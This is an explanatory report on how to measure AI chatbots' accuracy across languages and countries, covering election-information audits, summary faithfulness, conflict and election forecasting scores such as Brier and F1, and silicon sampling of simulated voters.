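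When an answer has no link, the assistant may not have searched the web. Before the 2024 European elections, GPT-4o gave the outgoing parliament's 705 seats instead of the new total of 720 when asked in Italian or German, but not when asked in French or Spanish. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) notes that the model seemed not to have used the web in either wrong case. The same product may therefore look up an answer in one language and rely on what it learned in training in another.

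### American voting rules in English and Spanish

Asking about one country in two languages gives a cleaner measure of the language gap. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested six models on 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states. The researchers asked every question in English and Spanish in June 2026, with web search on, and collected 900 answers per language. Seven analysts marked these against full correct answers that the researchers had already compiled from official sources.

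In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. One passage of the report puts the gap in accurate answers at 14 points, but its percentages differ by 16.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points |
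| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 23 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 points |

The 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its margin of error would be about 4 points if all the answers were independent. They are not, since six models answered each question, but even if only the 150 questions counted, the margin would be about 11 points.

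About 64% of the drop came from incomplete answers. Spanish answers more often gave the core rule but left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot. For "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices. The Spanish answers were no shorter than the English ones, and answers were not noticeably better in states where more people speak Spanish.

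Some of the models may have searched less in Spanish. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. In a separate set of questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones. If those shares also held for the practical questions, leaving out the answers without links would cut the gap roughly in half, but models may skip the search more often on some kinds of question.

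The separate set had leading questions with false or misleading claims, such as that noncitizens vote in large numbers. Models refuted the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, so the language gap nearly disappeared. Journalists have debunked most of these claims many times, and de la Fuente and colleagues caution that models might handle new or local rumours less well.

The audit's error rates are probably higher than they would be for the whole country because the researchers chose states whose rules had recently changed or caused disputes. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the models through programming interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer apps. The audit measured the language gap for Spanish, which has abundant text online, in a heavily covered country. The gap could be larger for Amharic or Khmer.

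Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports a smaller difference from an earlier test. In 2024, journalists and researchers put 25 questions to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found inaccuracies in 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones. With 125 answers per language, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is about 12 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Some of the questions also didn't name a country. When asked in Spanish about "federal only" voters, a category in Arizona, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico. The 2026 audit named the state in nearly every question, which largely removes that ambiguity.

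### Audits of elections in other countries

Audits of elections outside the English-speaking world tend to be smaller. *Inconsistent and Unreliable* (Weinmann and Allen, 2025) tested six chatbots for the non-profit Democracy Reporting International in January 2025, a month before Germany's federal election. Each chatbot was asked 15 questions about the electoral process, in both German and English. Gemini and Copilot declined all of them. The other four (Grok, Perplexity and two versions of ChatGPT) gave a total of 60 answers in each language.

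The published rates of false or misleading answers are 16% in German and 7% in English. These percentages are consistent with 90 responses per language, including refusals. That would mean the four chatbots made 14 errors in German and 6 in English, or 23% and 10% of the responses that weren't refusals. The difference of eight answers is close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. In German, all four chatbots gave the wrong date for when voters receive their polling notification, and three did not account for a 2023 reform that changed how the parliament's seats are allocated. Democracy Reporting International also tested four chatbots before Tunisia's 2024 presidential election and found their information on voting procedures unreliable.

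*Boca de IA* (2026), an audit by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, covers seven chatbots before Brazil's 2026 election. In May, researchers gave each chatbot 12 prompts in Portuguese and found factual errors in about 4% of answers, or around three. The typical error was an outdated party affiliation. DeepSeek, for example, placed the presidential hopeful Ronaldo Caiado in a party he had left. The error rate isn't comparable to the German one because most of the Brazilian prompts asked who the best candidate was, which gave the chatbots fewer facts to get wrong. The audit focused more on chatbots ranking candidates, which Brazil's electoral court had banned. The share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% in March, before the ban took effect, to 78% in May.

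Voting advice can be partly checked when the questions come from a tool that records each party's position. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written by Simon for the civil liberties group Liberties, describes a test of ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election campaign. Researchers wrote five sets of beliefs, each matching one party, and ran each set ten times for each type of question. The chatbots usually recognised supporters of the governing party, Fidesz, but often directed supporters of Tisza, the eventual winner, to other parties. Tisza became prominent only in 2024, so models may have learned less about it than about Fidesz. The test cannot confirm this, because the parties also differed in other ways, such as whether they were in government.

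None of these audits used matched questions about several countries, so they do not measure the gap between countries. A researcher could ask a model how citizens abroad vote, when the polls close and who decides complaints in each country, then check the answers with that country's electoral commission. Researchers can easily write a question with a false premise by accident. Weinmann and Allen asked how a resident of Germany registers to vote, but the authorities there enrol residents automatically.

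Refusals also complicate comparisons between languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that in the 2024 elections, Copilot applied its election safeguards far more effectively to English prompts than to German or Dutch ones. A test that counts refusals as errors would have made Copilot look worse in English, even though it protected English-speaking users better from wrong answers. Safeguards can also change within weeks. CyberScoop reported that in February 2026, between two rounds of an American test, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for election queries in private browsing mode and returned only links. An audit in two languages should therefore collect both sets of answers on the same days.

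### Summaries of a text the user supplies

When an analyst pastes in an article and asks for a summary, the model does not need to search, so the main question is faithfulness, meaning whether the summary contains only what the text supports. Models that find the right article can still misreport it. In the broadcasters' study, 15% of answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's reporting contained a significant inaccuracy. In one answer, ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words about a minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the Lithuanian article it cited named the right speaker.

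There is little direct evidence on how the faithfulness of summaries varies with language. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) comes closest to the right design. Professional translators translated the text from three collections of screenshots into nine other languages, three models summarised every version, and another model scored each summary against the text in the same language. Within each model family, average faithfulness scores differed by at most 0.12 points out of 10 across the ten languages. This is reassuring, but text from screenshots is easier to summarise faithfully than a long article about a coalition crisis. Scores for invented content, measured separately, were all between 9.95 and 10, too close together to reveal much difference between languages.

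The model that scores the summaries may also be too lenient. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two models checked the same 1,000 Bengali summaries written by a small model. GPT-5.2 found invented content in none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 25.5%. Five human annotators then reviewed 200 of the summaries, and their marks showed that GPT-5.2 gave high scores to summaries with minor factual errors.

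Automatic graders are a particular problem for comparing languages, because they are weaker where the models behind them are weaker. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) found a consistent relationship between a model's general ability in a language and its ability to judge summaries in it. Suppose that 10% of English summaries and 20% of Bengali ones contain an error, and that the automatic grader catches 90% of the English errors but only 45% of the Bengali ones. The measured error rate will be 9% in both languages, even though the true rate is twice as high in Bengali.

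Researchers can check an automatic grader by having native speakers grade about 100 summaries in each language and publishing the share of errors that the grader caught. The articles should come from the local press, with a professional English translation of each, so that the model summarises the same story in both languages. Before seeing any summaries, a local editor can list the points a good summary must include, such as which minister resigned, so that graders also penalise omissions.

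## Testing forecasts of conflicts and other events

To test whether a model predicts escalation a month ahead as well for eastern Congo as for Ukraine, a researcher has to collect many forecasts for each war, check them against the outcomes and compare the errors. The comparison can mislead if the model has already read about the outcomes. It can also mislead because some wars escalate more often than others, which changes the usual scores even when the model is equally good at forecasting both.

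### Events the model has not read about

Researchers can easily misjudge which events are new to every model in a test. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as new to the Claude models. That date is after the earliest Claude training cutoff, March 2025, but the paper lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could therefore have been trained on the answers to some of these questions. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better on them than the other Claude models, so any leak was probably small. But a leak could easily distort a comparison between countries, because training data is more likely to cover a recent election in Germany than one in Malawi.

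Researchers can also test a model's parametric knowledge by asking a question alone, or come closer to an analyst's work by attaching recent news. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, supplied news about the war that broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only articles published before each one. They asked 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

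The pool of articles grew from 158 at the first time point to 1,787 at the last. The same search would probably find far fewer articles about a week of fighting in Myanmar, so a regional comparison should record how many articles the model received for each question. Asking every question both with and without news would also show how much of any gap between regions comes from the news supply.

Each question needs a deadline and the same wording for every country. "Will ACLED record more deaths from political violence in [country] in March than in February?" works for both Congo and Ukraine. Li, Li and Zhou used questions without deadlines, so they gave each event at least a week to happen and counted it as a "no" if it hadn't. They acknowledge that some of these could still become a "yes".

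### The Brier score and the base rate

The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

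A raw Brier score means little without the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the cases tested. If a conflict escalates in 25% of months, a forecaster who knows only that figure can answer 25% every month and score b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, so 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If another conflict escalates in only 4% of months, the same strategy scores about 0.04. A model that scores 0.10 on both conflicts does better than this simple forecast on the first and much worse on the second.

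| | 25% of months are escalations | 4% of months are escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Model's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score for always giving the base rate | 0.1875 | 0.0384 |
| Skill: 1 − (model ÷ base rate) | 0.47 | −1.60 |

The skill score in the last row is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as the base rate and negative for worse ones. It is the fairer figure for comparing regions, but it becomes unstable when events are very rare, because the divisor is tiny and a few bad forecasts can push the score far below zero.

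Another way to handle the base rate is to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it isn't. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, so it depends only on the events. Two regions with different base rates will differ in uncertainty regardless of the forecasts, so a report on a country gap should give reliability and resolution separately.

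Without being given any news, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the Polymarket questions, 11–15% better than the roughly 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate. Li, Li and Cong calculated that base rate from the same questions they were scoring, which a real forecaster could not do, so the comparison slightly understates the models' skill. In a regional test, the base rate for each country should come from earlier years.

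Researchers should also ask for the probability that the event will happen, rather than for an answer and a confidence level. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked for a yes or no plus a confidence between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, the worst possible score would have been 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, with the model barely confident when right and fully confident when wrong. Probably the model sometimes gave its confidence in a "no", and the scoring treated that number as the probability of a "yes".

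### F1 and yes-or-no forecasts

Many conflict studies ask for a yes or no instead of a probability. Accuracy is a poor score for these forecasts, because a model that never predicts an escalation is right 96% of the time in a place where 4% of months bring one. Researchers often use F1 instead, as Zhu did for politicians' careers. For forecasts, the two shares it combines are precision, the share of alarms that were right, and recall, the share of events that the model caught:

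F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A forecaster who raises 20 alarms, 10 of them right, and misses 10 other events has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.5. F1 does not count the months that the forecaster correctly predicted would be quiet.

F1 also depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of months with an escalation. A forecaster who predicts escalation every month catches every one, and the share of those predictions that are correct equals b. The F1 for this strategy is 2b ÷ (1 + b), or 0.40 when b is 25% and 0.08 when b is 4%. An F1 of 0.30 is therefore worse than always predicting escalation at the 25% base rate and much better at the 4% rate. Any regional table of F1 scores should include this "always yes" score for each region.

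### Escalation in 22 conflict zones

The most direct test of whether conflict forecasts vary with media coverage is by Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*. It covers 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026 and starts by measuring coverage:

attention ratio = average news articles per month ÷ average conflict events per month

The articles come from GDELT, a database that indexes online news, mostly in English, and the events come from ACLED. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a 224-fold difference before rounding. South Sudan had 1.02, Ukraine 4.21 and Iran 12.12. Since ACLED probably misses more events in neglected countries, the true range may be wider.

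Nemkova then sorted the countries into three groups by the number of articles per event. Seven had up to 2: Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Eleven had between 2 and 10. Four had more than 10: Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland.

The task was to predict whether deaths in a 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level. The test set contains 660 cases, covering the latest 30 months for each country, and 132 of the cases were escalations. In the first round, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o received only the country's name and the dates. In the second, they also received the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months.

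For comparison, the study includes a rule that predicts escalation whenever deaths are already rising quickly, and a logistic regression. The regression, a standard statistical method that learns from past cases to estimate probabilities, used eleven measurements of recent violence, such as total deaths and the largest death toll in a single event, but not the identity of the country. The F1 scores are as follows.

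| Forecaster | Least covered (210 cases, 53 escalations) | Middle (330 cases, 74 escalations) | Most covered (120 cases, 5 escalations) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Rising-deaths rule | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 | 0.306 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
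| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries, so its score there is the same as if it had always answered yes. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most covered countries and missed all five escalations. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones rather than forecasting conflicts, and that people in neglected conflicts get qualitatively worse service from AI.

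Adding event counts lowered both models' overall scores. Llama's score for the least covered countries fell partly because F1 rewards constant alarms, and it raised only 70 instead of 210. Those alarms were slightly more accurate, with 30% right instead of 25%. GPT-4o did worse by any measure. Outside the most covered group, only 17% of its alarms were right, while 24% of the cases were escalations, so picking months at random would have done at least as well.

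One possible reason is that the task defines escalation by comparing deaths with their recent level, so a further rise is less likely after a month of heavy fighting. A model that treats a high count as a sign of worse to come will tend to choose the wrong months. Nemkova suggests that the models also lack a baseline for each country, since 200 events in three months means something different in Myanmar than in South Sudan.

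### How much the 22-country study shows about coverage

The regression had recent death tolls and past cases to learn from, but the models received neither, contrary to Nemkova's argument that they had everything the regression had and more. GPT-4o's training data ends around October 2023, and the test months run from September 2023 to February 2026. A forecaster who knows only that the country is Somalia and the month is March 2025 has no reason to give a different answer for April, so a model given this prompt can be expected to repeat its answer every month.

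The event counts did not make the comparison fair either. They covered the three months before the period that the regression used, and they counted events, while the task was about deaths. A fairer test would give the models the same eleven measurements, along with some past cases and their outcomes.

The results by country also weaken the case for a link with coverage. How often a model predicted escalation in each country can be calculated from its precision and recall. Llama predicted escalation in all 30 months for Israel, which had the most articles per event, and for Ukraine, which had the most articles overall. It did the same for Haiti, Mali, Palestine, Sudan and the seven least covered countries. It never predicted escalation for Colombia, Lebanon, Mexico, Belarus or Poland. Llama therefore gave the same answer every month for 18 of the 22 countries. GPT-4o did so for 14, always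 answering "yes" for five and "no" for nine. Both models seem to sort countries by reputation, even those with well-covered wars.

The total number of articles about a country is probably a better guide than the attention ratio to how much text about it reached the models, and so to what they could have learned. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles but falls in the middle group because it also had 266,664 recorded events, while Belarus and Poland are in the most covered group because they had little conflict. The ratio is a good measure of how neglected a war is relative to its violence.

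The most covered countries had only five escalations, four in Iran, one in Israel and none in Belarus or Poland, which is too few to support any claim about the group. The margin of error on a catch rate depends on the number of escalations, not the number of quiet months. It is about 44 points in either direction with five escalations, and about 13 with the 53 in the least covered group. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 100 escalations, or 400 cases if 25% are escalations and 2,500 if 4% are. Researchers may have to add more countries or years to the quiet group.

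The regression, which is the benchmark for the main finding, raised 256 alarms, of which 78 were right, and missed 54 escalations. Its lead over Llama is 0.028, which could be due to chance, since the test included only 132 escalations. For the least covered countries, its F1 was no better than that of always raising an alarm, though it raised 117 alarms instead of 210. An aid agency that can respond to only a few warnings would prefer the regression, but neither is a strong early-warning system.

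Finally, both models date from 2024, and the study did not test models that reason at length before answering or models that can search the web. Its strongest result, that two older models could not tell one month from another when given only a name and a date, is narrower than its title.

### Supplying more evidence

A later study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), gave the same two models much more information. They received conflict statistics, social and economic indicators, and predictions from two machine-learning systems. The models had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of their recent level in 310 cases, 62 each from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine. GPT-4o caught one of 65 escalations and had an F1 of 0.028. Llama's F1 was 0.278, below the 0.347 it would have scored by always predicting escalation.

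The study mainly tested ways of making a model reconsider its forecast. In the most successful one, the model identified the type of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources, and then followed an instruction written for that type. This table shows Llama's F1 by country.

| Country | Single forecast | With targeted reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| Myanmar | 0.000 | 0.353 |
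| Somalia | 0.427 | 0.475 |
| Sudan | 0.233 | 0.373 |
| Ukraine | 0.167 | 0.500 |

Forecast scores for individual countries do not follow the amount of English text about them. Somalia scored far higher than Ukraine, which has vastly more coverage, at least partly because Somalia had the most escalations, 18 in 62 cases. Llama predicted escalation in Myanmar every month when given only the country's name, but predicted none of the eight escalations there when given detailed evidence. The direction of a model's errors therefore seems to depend at least as much on the prompt as on the country.

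Reconsidering raised Llama's overall score to 0.379, but the 95% confidence interval (0.322 to 0.436) includes the score for constant alarm. The method helped little on 300 cases from 12 other countries, including Congo, Iran and Colombia, where it scored 0.280, compared with 0.260 for a single forecast and 0.290 for a simpler way of reconsidering. Every method scored zero on five countries, including Congo and Israel, because the sample contained almost no escalations there.

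*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy et al., 2025), an earlier study, directly compared parametric knowledge with retrieval. GPT-4 and Llama 2 made forecasts one month at a time, from 2020 to 2024, for three countries in the Horn of Africa and two in the Middle East. They chose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace, and estimated the number of deaths. In the retrieval condition, they also received a summary of three months of news, two measures of the tone of events and coverage, and weekly death tolls from ACLED. The table shows how far GPT-4's estimates of monthly deaths were from the true figures on average.

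| Country | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |
| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |

Retrieval cut the error by more than half for Israel and by 45% for Iran but did not reduce it for any of the African countries. If this is right, it resembles the fact-checking results, in which access to Wikipedia widened the gap between regions.

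The published tables appear to contain copying errors. GPT-4's figures for Ethiopia are identical to four decimal places with and without retrieval, on every measure. Llama 2's figures for Israel without retrieval are the same as GPT-4's figures for Israel with retrieval. At least one set must be wrong, and it may be the one that shows GPT-4's large improvement for Israel. Average errors are also hard to compare between countries because deadlier wars allow larger errors. Many test months fell before the models' training cutoffs, so some forecasts made without retrieval may reproduce outcomes from the training data.

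Without retrieval, GPT-4's choices for Sudan were right 75% of the time, but its precision and recall were exactly what a model would get by giving the same label in all 59 months. A model can therefore have high accuracy without detecting any change.

### Votes at the United Nations

Results from the UN Security Council appear to point the other way. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected draft resolutions and votes from 1994 to 2024. They gave GPT-4o the text of a draft and asked it to vote as a particular country's representative and to say whether the Council would adopt the draft. The scores below depend on whether the countries that wrote the draft belonged to the UN's Western group, which includes countries such as Canada and Australia.

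| Measure | Western drafts | Other drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Countries' votes: balanced accuracy | 0.537 | 0.690 |
| Countries' votes: area under the precision-recall curve | 0.524 | 0.346 |
| Adoption: balanced accuracy | 0.815 | 0.824 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on "in favour", "against" and "abstain" votes, calculated separately for each type. Researchers use it here because about 98% of votes were in favour, so a model that always answered "in favour" would have an ordinary accuracy of about 0.98 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.333.

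GPT-4o was 15 points better at predicting votes on drafts from outside the West than on Western drafts. The drafts are grouped by who wrote them, but all 15 Security Council members vote on each one, so this does not show that the model understands non-Western countries better. Predicting the votes on a Western draft means predicting how Russia, China or Kenya will react. Western drafts may simply be more contentious, since Russia voted against or abstained on 68 drafts that the United States had helped to write, and China on 52. To compare how well the model understands different countries, a researcher would have to group the results by the country casting the vote.

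The 15-point difference also depends on very few votes. The full set of 17,430 votes contains only 16 votes against, and the researchers put half of the rarer votes in the test. About eight votes therefore determine a third of the balanced accuracy. If four of them concerned non-Western drafts, one more right or wrong prediction would move that group's score by 8 points. The second row of the table summarizes the same predictions with a different measure, on which Western drafts do better. For adoption, the two groups score almost the same.

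Memory may also explain part of GPT-4o's accuracy. Its balanced accuracy was 0.675 for votes before its October 2023 cutoff and 0.528 for later ones. Its results for adoption did not drop. The paper's appendix is the better place to check these numbers, because the main results table seems to have swapped the columns for votes and adoption.

### General forecasting benchmarks

Large forecasting benchmarks show that models have improved rapidly, but they show little about how performance varies by region. The best known, ForecastBench, asks models about future events and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that superforecasters still outperformed every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. By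 July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment rather than on both groups answering the same questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know what kinds of questions to expect. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and so has an interest in the matter, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with human forecasters.

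The greater problem for measuring a country gap is how the results are grouped. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, gives an overall score and separate scores for "market" and "dataset" questions, but no regional scores. Market questions come from prediction sites, and software generates dataset questions from sources such as ACLED and stock prices. A system could match superforecasters overall while doing well on American inflation and badly on violence in the Sahel.

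A forecasting system's relative performance can depend on the mix of questions, even apart from geography. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, found that the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than the market consensus on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market.

Other benchmarks break their results down by topic. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and gave them summaries of recent news. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall Brier score, 0.135, and scored 0.120 on politics and governance. The examples of political questions concern Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, so a good politics score may mostly reflect American politics. DeepSeek's two models did not answer nine questions about relations between China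 and Taiwan, which Lu attributes to censorship in the company's own service, and an average over only the answered questions would not show this gap.

Karkar and Chopra found that, without news, GPT-5 got 84% of geopolitical questions right, compared with 56% of finance questions. Adding news left its accuracy on geopolitics unchanged but lowered GPT-4.1's from 88% to 76%. In some examples from other topics, models gave too much weight to the latest headlines or to rumours. With 25 questions per topic, the margin of error on 84% is about 14 points, so the results can't be broken down by region. The Polymarket test has the same problem, with only 34 geopolitical questions, on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

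### Models from 2026

The test on the Middle East war is one of the few to use models released in 2026. Li, Li and Zhou read every answer and found that the models often reasoned well about military deployments, deterrence and incentives. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones involving many actors. On 27 February, for example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks between the United States and Iran, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely to remain the main American strategy. American and Israeli strikes began the next day.

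The study covers one war that received heavy news coverage worldwide, so it shows what recent models can do with abundant news but offers no evidence on Sudan or Myanmar. No published test seems to compare 2026 models' forecasts for matched events in different regions, so it is unknown whether the gains on general benchmarks extend to countries with little news coverage.

ForecastBench generates questions from ACLED, which identifies the country of each event, so its organisers could publish Brier scores and base rates by region without collecting new data. A team starting from scratch could ask about 20 countries per region every month, giving 240 forecasts per region in a year, and report each skill score with the number of events it is based on.

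Such a test should also use a stronger baseline than a simple regression. VIEWS, an academic early-warning system for political violence, publishes monthly forecasts of conflict deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses VIEWS as a benchmark for Africa and the Middle East, where the system forecasts up to 36 months ahead for both countries and small areas. Because VIEWS published these forecasts before the events, a researcher can compare them with a language model's forecasts for the same months.

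Forecasts of death tolls need to be scored separately for each country, because an average across countries would mostly measure how well a system forecasts the largest wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, including Ukraine with 57,166 deaths and Congo with 14,537. An error of 10% would be about 5,700 deaths in Ukraine but only 1,450 in Congo.

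## Testing predictions of elections and public opinion

Researchers use language models to predict votes and opinions in two ways. They can ask a model directly, for example what share of the vote the Social Democrats will win in Bavaria. They can also describe thousands of voters to the model one at a time, ask how each would vote and add up the answers, a method called silicon sampling. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, put the cost of simulating 5,000 South Korean voters at about $0.25. Silicon sampling would be most useful in countries with few polls, but those are often the countries that models' training data covers least.

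### Asking directly for a vote share

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked models for Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 vote in each American state. They also asked for the share that Germany's Social Democrats (SPD) would win in each of the 16 German states in 2025. The prompts listed the party's earlier results in the state, back to 1976 in the US and 1980 in Germany. Both elections came after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers asked each question 30 times, took the median answer and calculated the error like this:

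error = |predicted share − true share| ÷ true share

| Model | Harris, by US state | SPD, by German state |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Most of this apparently huge country gap probably comes from the test's design. As in the World Bank test, the same miss produces a larger relative error when the true number is smaller. Missing by 5 points gives an error of 0.10 for a party with 48% of the vote and 0.30 for one with 16.4%, the SPD's national result.

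The SPD's vote share also changed far more, falling from 25.7% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2025, while the Democrats' share fell by only about three points between 2020 and 2024. Repeating the previous national result would have given an error of 0.57 for the SPD and 0.06 for Harris, close to what most of the models scored.

GPT-4's error of 0.96 seems to have another cause. When the researchers used its most common answer instead of the median, the error was exactly 1.00 with no variation, as it would be if GPT-4 had answered 0% for every state. GPT-4 may have declined to predict and entered zero, as Mistral 7B did when asked about Tesla's future revenue.

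One party's vote share is also a poor measure of a multi-party election. It nearly determines the winner in the United States, but in Germany the SPD's share doesn't show which party came first or which small parties passed the threshold for seats. Even in the US, modest errors in predicted vote shares can add up to a wrong result. The state predictions of Llama 2 7B implied 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312.

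A fairer test would score every party in both countries and compare the model with the last result and the final polls. Measures of rank order also need care. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of elections in seven countries, compared the predicted and actual order of the parties by seats. For the US it checked only which party won the most seats, because with two parties the winner determines the order. A random guess picks the winner half the time with two parties and one time in six with six.

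### Building simulated voters

A silicon sample starts with a survey of real people. Ideally, the survey is recent, asks the same questions in every country and includes political attitudes, but few surveys do all three. For the 2024 European Parliament elections, *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) used a Eurobarometer survey that covers all 27 EU countries but was a year old. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey of 3,880 Czechs. Kang drew 5,000 people from South Korean census records and assigned them political leanings based on a separate survey.

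The researcher then turns each respondent's answers into a short profile. One Czech profile describes a 43-year-old man without a school-leaving certificate who lives in a village in the Beroun district, works full time and isn't very interested in politics. The Eurobarometer profiles could also include a person's place on the left-right scale and trust in the EU. Including attitudes usually makes predictions more accurate, but it also leaves less for the model to infer. If the profile names a person's favourite party, the model needs little knowledge of the country.

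The prompt should name the parties on the ballot. Neruda and colleagues wrote their prompts in Czech. Von der Heyde and colleagues used English prompts for all 27 countries and repeated the test in the local language for some of them, which separates the effect of prompt language from differences between countries.

The model can then name one party or give probabilities. Neruda and colleagues asked for the probability that the person voted and, if so, the probability of each party. They calculated each party's share like this:

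party's share = sum of (chance of voting × chance of choosing the party) ÷ sum of (chance of voting)

Suppose one person is 90% likely to vote and 60% likely to choose party A, and another is 30% likely to vote and 20% likely to choose it. Party A gets 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60 of an expected 1.2 votes, or 50%. This calculation assumes that each person's party probabilities add up to 100%. If the survey over-represents some groups, the researcher also has to weight each person.

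Finally, the researcher compares the total with the official result, and the individual answers with people's survey responses. A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) shows this with six prompts and three models, though on only two questions in one country.

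### The 2024 European Parliament elections

Before the European elections, von der Heyde and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the profiles of 26,047 Eurobarometer participants, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024). The model could not have memorised the result because the vote had not yet taken place.

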